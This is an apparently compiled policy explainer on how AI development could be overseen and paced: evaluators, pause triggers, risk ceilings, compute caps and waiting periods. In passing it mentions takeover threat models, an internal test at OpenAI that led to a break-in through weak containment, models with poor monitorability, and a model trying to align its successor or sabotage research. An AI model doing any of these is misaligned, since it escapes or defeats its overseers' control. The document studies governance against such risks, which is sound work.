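The International AI Safety Report came out of a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. They published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but it doesn't recommend policies.

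The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years and must produce a report every year for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments. The panel may not tell governments what to do, and it doesn't cover military uses of AI.

Neither panel has a right to examine unreleased models, so both work mainly from what companies and researchers choose to disclose. Annual reports are also slow for such a fast-moving field. They are most useful to the many governments without their own testers, because they provide a common account of the evidence before negotiations start.

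### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, whether or not its rivals did the same. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given such access to six people from METR. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

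OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations:

- METR.
- Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models scheme or deceive.
- Transluce, which builds tools for examining how models behave.
- Goodfire, which studies their internal workings.

Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay a publication. The agreements were a few weeks old in early December, so it is too soon to know how OpenAI will use these rights.

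METR has published its October assessment of Anthropic, and the redactions in it show that even a narrow right to redact can matter a great deal.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but less authority. A bank can't remove its examiners, and their agency can order it to change its practices. METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them, and their main power is to tell the public that something is wrong. That could still strongly deter a company that markets itself on safety.

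### What can each review see and stop?

| Review | Legal basis | Frequency | Access | What the public sees | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | Voluntary agreements | Around releases | Models, including some before release | Little since June 2026 | None |
| Framework under the June 2026 order | Executive order; voluntary for companies | Up to 30 days before a release | Models above a classified threshold | Almost nothing | None formally; officials have used export controls separately |
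| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge | Auditors due by 31 December 2026; no set cycle | Internal controls, during training and deployment | No deadline for a public report | None for outsiders; boards can stop their own company |
| California SB 53 | State law | Yearly framework; reports on new models; quarterly summaries of internal-use risks | The company assesses itself | Framework and model reports, with redactions | None; fines |
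| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | State law | Yearly framework; reports on new models | The company assesses itself | Framework and model reports, with redactions | None; fines |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | State law | Yearly framework; yearly audit from 2028 | Auditor sees the necessary materials; the state gets a redacted report | Audit summary and redacted report | Only over companies that haven't filed a disclosure statement; fines |
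| EU AI Act | EU law, with a voluntary code | Each new model; yearly framework assessment under the code | AI Office can demand documents and test models | Some summaries | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | Around releases, plus research | Models, including some before release | Some results and trend reports | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Mandate from participating governments | About yearly, with updates | Mostly published evidence | Everything | None |
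| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | Yearly | Mostly published evidence | Its reports | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Agreement with the company | Continuous | Like an employee's | Reports, with narrow redactions | None |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Agreements with the company | Continuous, within an agreed scope | Varies with the scope | Reports, with redactions and possible delays | None |

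No outside body reviews a model's expected capability before training and decides whether the run may start. The EU's notification rule comes closest, because a company may know in advance that a run will pass the threshold, but the notice is mainly about the amount of compute. The accord covers training, but the company runs the controls. Embedded evaluators can also watch a model during training if their access allows it.

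The state laws cover internal use, mostly through documents the company writes itself. CAISI, the NSA's group and the British institute usually see a model shortly before release, when the company's staff may already have been using it for months.

State law could require OpenAI to report an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test, after it happened. An embedded evaluator might have noticed the weak containment before the test and warned the company, but could not have ordered the company to stop the test.

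Governments' strongest powers apply when a model goes on sale, so a company can avoid most of them by keeping its best model for its own use.

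## What should trigger a pause, and what should end it?

Reviewers who could stop a company's work would also have to decide when to stop it and when to let it resume. If they set the rules only after an alarming discovery, every company would already know whether those rules would hurt it. Several schemes therefore set the conditions in advance. Some rely on a failed test, others on an expert panel or an estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

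### One failed test stops everyone

In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a dangerous discovery at one company makes its competitors pause too. It has five steps:

1. The developer or an outside body tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, delays similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
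3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. Developers resume once they reach a set safety threshold.

Participants would have to keep their frontier weights private, since nobody can recall published ones. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether developers should stop related research or just stop publishing it. Developers who only stop publishing can keep improving their algorithms during the pause, which would add to the overhang.

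The scheme doesn't define which models count as "similar". If the definition is narrow, a competitor could carry on with a model that is nearly as dangerous, but if it is broad, a single failed test could halt the whole industry, which would make false alarms more disruptive. Suppose five companies each test four harmless models a year, and each model has a 2% chance of failing. Each company then has about an 8% chance of a false alarm in a year. If a false alarm at any company stops all five, the chance that they are all stopped at least once in the year is about 33%.

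Alaga and Schuett want a very high danger threshold for this reason, though they admit that it could miss a dangerous model. They cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought AI labs should pause if they find "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but it is much harder to agree on which capabilities are dangerous enough.

They describe four ways to run the scheme:

| Version | Who tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume | Main weakness |
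|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself | Money and prestige may outweigh public pressure |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | Developers together | May break antitrust law; a company can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor | Developers must trust one body with decisions worth billions |
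| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator, with fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice | Needs new laws, or a stretch of existing ones |

Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising, because it would be fairly effective and companies might agree to it. Using several auditors would give developers more choice, but a company falling behind might then try to trigger a pause to catch up.

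In 2023, ARC Evals was thought to be the only organisation that could act as a shared auditor. Now called METR, it has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies therefore already share an auditor of sorts, but neither has promised to pause if METR finds a problem at the other.

### A panel declares that the moment has come

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a trigger for a much broader problem in a note published by Forethought, a research organisation. He thinks AI could speed up technological development as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Governments might then have only months or a few years to deal with new weapons, automated armies, claims on resources in space and the rights of digital minds.

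Under his plan, a panel of leading experts would declare when this "intelligence explosion" had begun. Benchmarks of AI capability, investment and economic growth would guide the panel, but its members would make the final decision. Ideally they would declare it before AI could seize control or give one country overwhelming power, but late enough for politicians to see what was coming and for AI to help them think it through.

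The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier development for one month after the declaration. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties, including any limits on further AI development. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal model weights. MacAskill expects that the United States would still make the final decisions, much as it wrote most of the UN Charter.

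He answers several objections:

- **The leader has no reason to stop.** MacAskill replies that a pause would make theft, supply cut-offs and pre-emptive attacks less likely, and that national leaders may fear the upheaval themselves.
- **The United States could ignore the treaties once it was powerful enough.** It might honour them anyway, he argues, and negotiators could build in guarantees, such as moving further development into an international project.
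- **A month may be too long or too short.** MacAskill expects the leading country to have more than a month's lead and the transition to take months or years. He concedes that the plan could fail if the lead is small. If the transition could be very fast, the pause would have to start automatically.
- **Rivals would get another month to steal the technology.** He thinks they would gain more from joining the convention.
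- **Governments should regulate now instead.** He considers this the best alternative, but thinks they would lose the benefit of better information and AI advice. A planned convention would also encourage people to draft rules beforehand.

The American lead over China is probably long enough for a one-month pause. The AI Futures Project estimated it in the summer at four to eight months. But a month is very little time for writing treaties. This year's Non-Proliferation Treaty conference lasted about as long and couldn't agree on a document about an existing treaty. MacAskill would allow an extension, but the United States would be deciding on it as its lead shrank.

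One reader of MacAskill's note worried that the explosion might never come, and that governments might neglect gradual dangers while they waited for it. The panel could also declare the explosion too early. The plan leaves open who would appoint the panel, which would matter a great deal to any government that wanted to avoid a pause.

### Thresholds for automated research

The Institute for Progress (IFP) would set its thresholds for automated research as if-then rules, so nothing would change for a company until it crossed one. Noah Smith, who published IFP's analysis on his economics blog Noahpinion, thinks the biggest question in the debate on pacing is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

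If-then rules let people who disagree about the future support the same policy. Someone who expects automated research to stall can accept a rule that takes effect only if it doesn't. But the rule needs a threshold that outsiders can recognise, and measures of research automation are still poor.

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start at about the milestone it calls Automated Coder, though its members disagree about whether to start now. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. The members' median forecasts for it range from 2027 to 2030.

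This milestone would be awkward to use as a legal trigger, because no company is going to fire all its engineers to test whether AI has reached it. Regulators would have to rely on the company's opinion or on indirect evidence. The AI Futures Project itself warns that AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees it has passed this one.

### Safeguards before the next step

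In Altman and Brockman's November essay, OpenAI proposes requiring companies to show that they have "sufficient safeguards" before they go beyond each capability threshold, starting with the ability to monitor their models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the essay's limits on superintelligence could loosen as confidence in safety, security and alignment grows, and as people themselves become more capable.

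These limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned model, so passing an alignment test would not be enough to lift them. Altman and Brockman argue that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", however well aligned it is.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, read OpenAI's essay as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". His complaint is reasonable because the proposal still lacks a first limit and a judge. But it is too harsh on the principle, since a movable limit can still constrain a company that has to prove something before moving it.

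The monitoring requirement could already be hard to meet. One method is to read the reasoning that a model writes as it works, which helps only if that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called the lack of monitorability in OpenAI's Astra model alarming. If he is right, OpenAI might have trouble meeting its own starting condition.

OpenAI already has internal thresholds, but they can be hard to apply, as Astra shows. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, disclosed "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the company's Critical threshold for hacking ability. Starting a pause when a model *may* meet the threshold is safer than waiting until it definitely does, which gives the company a reason to keep the evidence preliminary, provided that further testing can lift the pause quickly.

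In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, calling for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, but OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" for AI because each new level of capability brings complications that are hard to foresee.

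### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project proposes directly limiting the risk that dangerous capabilities create. Several independent assessors would get employee-level access to each frontier company and estimate the chance that its work over a coming period would lead to catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates for each company and require it to stay below a ceiling. A company that exceeded the ceiling would have to slow down, add safeguards or stop.

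The group's example is a ceiling of about 1% a month for each of three companies. If each company stays exactly at the ceiling and the risks are independent, the total works out like this:

1. One company gets through a month without a catastrophe with probability 0.99.
2. All three get through that month with probability 0.99<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.97.
3. Over 17 months there are 3 × 17 = 51 company-months, and the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99<sup>51</sup>, or about 0.60.
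4. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 40%.

The group chose the 40% ceiling by asking how far the United States could lower the risk on its own while staying ahead of China. If China adopted similar rules, the United States could lower the ceiling.

A monthly ceiling for each company does not cap the total, as other combinations show:

| Monthly risk per company | Companies | Months | Total risk, if independent |
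|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 17 | 40% |
| 1% | 3 | 30 | 60% |
| 1% | 6 | 17 | 64% |
| 2%, because assessors underestimated it by half | 3 | 17 | 64% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 17 | 5% |

If the ceiling makes companies take 30 months instead of 17, the extra time is useful only if it lowers the monthly risk. A better rule would limit total risk over the whole period and divide that limit among the companies. The calculation also assumes that the companies fail independently, but they use similar methods and might all fail together. If all three always failed in the same month or not at all, the total risk over 17 months would be only 16%.

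The group admits that a 1% risk per month is enormously high. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread evenly over a month, a 1% risk is about 14,000 times as high for each hour a company operates, and the failure could destroy humanity's future.

Assessors would also have to agree on what they were estimating. An AI takeover might happen gradually, so the AI Futures Project considers defining it by an early sign, such as when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centres. A late sign, such as a billion deaths, would be easier to agree on, but governments might have lost the power to intervene by then. METR's risk assessment of the AI companies, a precedent for this work, included no numerical estimates.

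Because all of this takes preparation, the group would start with a cruder measure. Its simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models until officials can administer rules that allow training to resume.

### Are safety cases the right trigger now?

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published on the AI Futures Project's own blog on 30 November, argues against the version of this idea that is most popular in the industry. Under that version, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover makes two main objections.

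One objection is that this rule acts too late. Someone could steal a company's algorithms or a nearly finished model before the company deployed anything dangerous. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver expects. A pause that starts without warning also leaves little time for international talks, and a promise to stop later is less convincing to other countries than stopping now.

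The other is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of doing great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgments while companies pressed them for approval, and Westover expects them to end up approving dangerous work. Loose judgments also make it easier for officials to favour one company over another.

Westover also lists the opposite danger, that safety cases might hold up progress for too long. Both are possible. If nobody can make a convincing case, the outcome would depend more on how strict the auditors are than on the model. Work continued after METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report, which is mild evidence for Westover, though no law required Anthropic to stop.

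Westover would limit the use of AI in AI research now, before there is a mature science of risk assessment. Companies would use the time to secure themselves against foreign spies and work on alignment. Meanwhile, governments would seek an international ban lasting until there is a science of building powerful AI safely.

Amodei would tie restrictions more closely to risk. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train, test and contain their models, so the law should reward them for doing this well. In June he called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also favours tying restrictions to risk.

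The AI Futures Project worked out the advantages of this approach in the summer. A risk ceiling would slow companies most when models are most dangerous, whereas fixed speed limits add most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak. If a company caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, taking the model out of use would help more than slowing down, and a risk-based rule would reward the company for taking that step. The rule would also give companies a reason to choose safer but less efficient designs.

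These advantages depend on good risk estimates, which is why the AI Futures Project can call the risk-based approach ideal and still publish Westover's objections. Blunt limits would work better while estimates are poor, and risk-based rules could replace them as the estimates improve. Amodei's position isn't purely risk-based either, since his legislative proposals include speed limits.

Anthropic has promised to stop if it ever loses faith in building AI safely. That is also a trigger for a pause, but a weak one, because only Anthropic can say whether it has lost faith.

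### What should end a pause?

| Condition | Who could satisfy it | How the pause could last too long | How it could end too soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Nobody needs to | Governments keep extending it | The date arrives before anyone has solved the problem |
| A technical result | Developers and safety researchers | The standard is impossible to meet | A company keeps retaking the test until it passes |
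| Scientific consensus | The relevant experts | A small minority never agrees | Officials pick friendly experts or settle for a bare majority |
| A political vote | A legislature or the public | Deadlock, if the pause continues by default | Deadlock, if it lapses by default, or an economic slump |
| A rival catching up | The rival | Rivals fall further behind | A company exaggerates the threat |

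A date is the only one of these conditions certain to be met. Companies can plan for it and keep their staff, so they will accept it more readily, but they can also wait it out. MacAskill's month-long pause is meant to produce treaties, and a country that dislikes the drafts could stall until the pause ends.

If a pause ends only when a technical result is achieved, the people who want to resume have a reason to do the safety work. Alaga and Schuett suggest making the standard for resuming higher than the one the model failed, with harder and more varied tests. One good reason for this is that repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing each time, and its developer retries after superficial changes, it has about a 52% chance of passing at least once in seven independent attempts. Limiting retakes or using new tests each time would make passing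 by luck less likely.

No developer can prove that a model will never cause harm, so a law that required such proof would effectively be a permanent ban.

Consensus is harder to measure. The Statement on Superintelligence requires "broad scientific consensus" as well as strong public support, so either the experts or the public could keep its ban in place. If a tenth of experts will never accept that superintelligence is safe, a rule requiring 95% agreement would keep the ban forever, while a simple majority could lift it when nearly half of experts still expected disaster. Someone would also have to decide who counts as an expert, and many of the best-informed researchers work for the companies that want to resume. Westover's condition, a science of how to build powerful AI safely, is closer to a technical result, but someone would still have to declare that the science existed.

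A vote gives the decision to people who are accountable for it and who can weigh jobs and medicine as well as danger. Voters may also be impatient, especially if a pause succeeds and nothing terrible happens. The default if no vote passes also matters a great deal, because legislatures often fail to agree.

Some plans would end a pause because of what a rival does. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that companies commit to a safe speed limit, unless keeping to it would leave them behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) describes a fallback in case a global pause can't be achieved. Leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead allowed. If they were two months ahead of the nearest careless company, they would spend those two months on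 alignment and release their model at the last possible moment.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project would apply a similar test between countries. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume, as slowly as it safely could, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

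A careful developer may well need an exception like this, but it does not depend on whether the next model is safe. It also gives companies a reason to overestimate their rivals. Requiring an outside body to confirm that a rival is close and less cautious would make the exception harder to abuse.

### Would AI development ever start again?

Some people worry that a pause would never end, whatever its conditions. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that rapid progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that a pause would scare investors away and probably cause an AI winter, a long slump in funding. After that, AI would advance only as chips gradually improved. wolajacy thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

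Katja Grace thinks an extremely long stop is unlikely. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) compares worrying about one to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames, in case you can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people probably won't forget about it.

Grace is probably right that a pause would not become permanent, because a loss of investment would make restarting slower and more expensive, but not impossible. Rules can still outlast the reasons for them by decades, as America's ban on supersonic flight over land did. But far more money and power are at stake in AI than in supersonic flight, so many more people would push to lift a ban.

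A law could combine conditions to guard against ending a pause too early or too late. For instance, a pause could end as soon as an independent auditor confirmed that developers had met a safety standard, and lapse after two years unless the legislature voted to extend it. An impossible standard could then prolong the pause past two years only if legislators openly chose to allow it. But a deadlocked legislature could still let the pause lapse while the models were as dangerous as before.

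## How could the pace be limited without a full stop?

Westover wants to restrict AI research now, while nobody can reliably judge which models are dangerous. Two mechanisms could do this without halting frontier work. A compute cap limits how much of its computing power a company may use to make models more capable. A waiting period delays a company's use of a new model in that work. Unlike a risk ceiling, neither requires anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but someone still has to find out how a company uses its chips and models.

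### How a compute cap works

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a cap in detail. It would work like this:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and on what type of chip. For research jobs, the log includes the code and data, as well as any AI agent that launched the job. When a finished model does the work, the log records which model it was.
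2. The company converts the chip hours into a common unit, since an hour on a new chip is worth more than an hour on an old one. AI and human reviewers then sort the jobs into those that improve capability and those that don't. The company also estimates how much of its compute sat idle.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of projects, perhaps 30, that it didn't count as capability research.
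4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.
5. The company moves compute from capability research to customers and safety work until it is under the cap.

The first four steps don't slow development themselves, but they would let a company prove to its rivals that it had slowed down. That would help if the companies keep racing mainly because they distrust each other.

Dean and Larsen give an example of a company's compute before and after the change:

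| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results also feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, all other work | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't improve capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Work that improves capability falls from 66% of the total to 20%. The company could still earn money from the chips it took away from research, provided customers wanted to buy more than twice as much use of its existing models.

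In August, the AI Futures Project proposed that, instead of a cap, at least 70% of a company's compute go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The group assumed the safety research would also improve capability about as much as another 5% of compute would. In its model, these minimums start once a company has fully automated its software engineering. Raising the customers' share to 100% would turn the rule into a pause on frontier training, though a company could still stockpile training data for later and its engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

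Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimated on the AI Futures Project's blog that their proposed 15% cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They thought this was most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and wanted governments to use the year to set up something more durable. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and were "not very confident in any given detail".

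A formula in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a sense of how much a cap on compute for capability research would slow progress. In the formula, software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>, where labour includes the work of AI agents. If a cap cut capability research from 66% of compute to 15%, and people and agents could still do as much work as before, progress would continue at (15/66)<sup>0.45</sup>, or about half, of its old speed. But agents need chips too, and if labour fell by the same proportion as compute, progress would fall to less than a quarter of its old speed.

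The proposal differs from the cheapest plan in Gan's model, which takes compute only from customers. Gan finds that if customers would gain a lot from the finished frontier models, it is cheaper to take the extra safety compute from customers, because that doesn't delay the models. If they would gain less, it makes sense to take some from capability research as well. Larsen and Dean want the delay because it would give governments time. Customers also use much less of the compute in their example company, 21% compared with 45% in Gan's model.

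### Telling safety research from capability research

A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and a better product. A company can therefore easily describe capability research as safety research.

Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This makes the label harder to abuse, but much useful safety research would then compete with ordinary capability research for room under the cap. They admit there are many edge cases, but they think the exact definition isn't very important as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute it has counted as something else.

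The AI Futures Project's August plan would mostly avoid the problem by requiring publication. A company could count work towards its safety minimum only if it published the results and, with limited exceptions, the code. If it used its safety compute for capability research, it would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published everything, which is much easier than judging what each experiment was for.

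But a company that has to publish its experiments may avoid using its best code and algorithms in them, and safety research on outdated systems may be less useful. The plan would therefore exempt some code from publication in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditor for further redactions, but the auditor would see the full records and make sure any capability progress was published.

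The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough that a company would do little harm even if it spent all of it on capability. It would raise the minimum towards 25% if the work produced much more safety progress than capability progress. Publication also gives any capability discoveries to careless developers, which is another reason to start small. The group considers publication and a private version competitive options. In the private version, auditors would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using the findings in frontier models.

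### How a company could get around a cap

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would be enough against a company under strong pressure to cheat. They think further auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15% for capability research could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

The AI Futures Project worries most about misclassified research and about compute outside the company. For example, a company could pay a partner to run experiments on chips that the company's log doesn't cover. It could also sell access to a model, have the customer use it to generate training data, and buy the data back. The chip time would then count as serving a customer rather than as research. To prevent this, the project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

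The log would contain transcripts of what customers asked a model to do, except where the company had promised, for privacy, not to keep them. An auditor would have to check the compute used for those requests in some other way.

Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the disclosures through a channel where false reports carry penalties. Companies could begin by including them in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later add them to their financial disclosures. Financial disclosures are now a realistic option for Anthropic, which went public in November. Executives could still lie, and staff could mislead them, but a chief executive who is liable for the figures has a good reason to check them.

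### How a waiting period works

Amodei points out that companies have used AI to help build AI for years, for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme is full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to allow. A waiting period is his way of drawing a line between the two:

1. A company finishes training a frontier model that is significantly more capable than its earlier ones.
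2. For the next 60 to 90 days, it may not use the model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. The rule as he worded it would not stop the company from testing the model or selling it.
3. Its researchers carry on with older models.
4. The company can use the new model for capability research once the period ends. A qualified government agency could make the period substantially longer.

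In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a much longer wait. Under its proposal, only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier could do or assist with AI research. A company following this rule in December 2026 could use only models from March or earlier for that research.

The difference is large because models are improving quickly. If the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the frontier model can do tasks about 1.1 times as long as a model 14 days older can, 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as one 60 to 90 days older can, and nearly six times as long as one nine months older can. In practice, the gap would depend on when each company finished its models.

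During a 60-day waiting period, researchers can keep working with the old model, so the company loses less than 60 days of progress. If the wait lasts *w* days and the new model would make research *s* times faster, the researchers do work that would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new model, and the company loses *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. With a 60-day wait, it loses about five days if the new model would make research 10% faster, and 30 days if it would double the speed. These losses add up over successive models, and each slower generation also postpones the models after it.

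### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic promised on 30 November to start with a shorter wait "as an experiment". For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. It can use the model for safety research immediately.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main purpose was to gain time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

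Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). A single morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that shareholders expected the measures to cost much.

### How much delay would each measure buy?

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's measures and of the longer waiting period Amodei proposes. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a separate run of the same model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). The table also includes Larsen and Dean's estimate for a compute cap.

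| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
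| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year |

The six-week delay achieves so little because the company's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving algorithms and existing models, then use the better methods when the big run starts. Lifland thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate. The figure also leaves out the security and alignment work that Anthropic wanted the time for, which could be worth more than the delay.

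Gould and Bostock similarly explain that a 60-day wait has little effect because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two", but they conclude that his proposals would gain far less. In their results, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about twice its own length. If that ratio held for longer waits, gaining a year would require a wait of roughly six months.

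These estimates agree fairly well, but they all come from the AI Futures Project's model or its researchers, so they aren't independent of one another. Lifland's are also medians of wide distributions, and he calls them highly uncertain. For the 60–90-day wait, he generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version, though, covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities".

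The model's forecasts depend heavily on how quickly AI acquires research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant that splits this ability in two. One part is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold up at full scale. The other is judging whether a better score reflects something useful in the real world, which is harder to check and so harder to train. The AI Futures Project assumes taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin kept that rate for the first part but lowered it to half a standard deviation for the second.

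That change moved the date at which AI outperforms top experts in nearly every field from June 2027 to February 2029. The 20-month difference is almost five times the delay from a 60-day wait. ronbodkin's change would push back the date both with and without a waiting period, so it doesn't show that the estimates of delay are wrong by 20 months. But if progress is slower, each new model is less of an improvement on the last, so making researchers wait for it achieves less.

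Both versions also assume that compute grows by about 180% a year, however fast AI progresses. At that rate, a company that cut the share of its compute used for research from 66% to 15% would return to its original amount of research compute in about 17 months. It would still have far less than without the cap, but regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold research compute at a fixed level.

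*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete. A doubling time of four months would become eight. But this result assumes that AI can't set off runaway progress through better software alone, and many supporters of pacing fear such runaway progress most.

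### Which of the two would work better?

| | Compute cap | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | At once | Mostly later, when each new model speeds up research a lot |
| How a company could evade it | Use outside chips, mislabel research, or train on customers' data | Make many small upgrades, or let an outside firm do research with the new model |
| What an auditor has to check | The purpose of every large job | Which model helped with each piece of capability research, and when it finished training |
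| Effect on sales | More compute for customers | None, if the company may sell the model during the wait |

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic would rather restrict the internal use of new models than move compute away from research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a reply to Hubinger, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Ideally they would combine the two, to get the immediate slowdown of a cap and the longer-term benefits of a waiting period. They think the difference is small enough that supporters should push for whichever is more feasible. They also discuss a freeze, under which companies could never use models above a fixed level of capability for AI research.

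The case for a cap on chips is stronger if chips explain more of the recent acceleration than AI does. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's speed-up to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, which also speed up research. If so, keeping the newest model away from researchers would slow them less than METR's figure suggests. AI's share would grow as it took over more of the research.

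A waiting period would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or try to align its successor to itself. If the company sold the model during the wait, the public would learn what it could do before the company's researchers started using it. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate out of control have less reason to oppose a waiting period, because on their view it would hardly slow anything down.

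To check a waiting period, auditors would need much the same complete log of a company's compute as they would for a rule on compute use. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could run a forbidden model on chips that nobody was monitoring. Auditors would also have to decide whether an AI model had assisted with AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks is feasible with some trial and error. This all assumes that the company lets auditors in, which a rival country might not.

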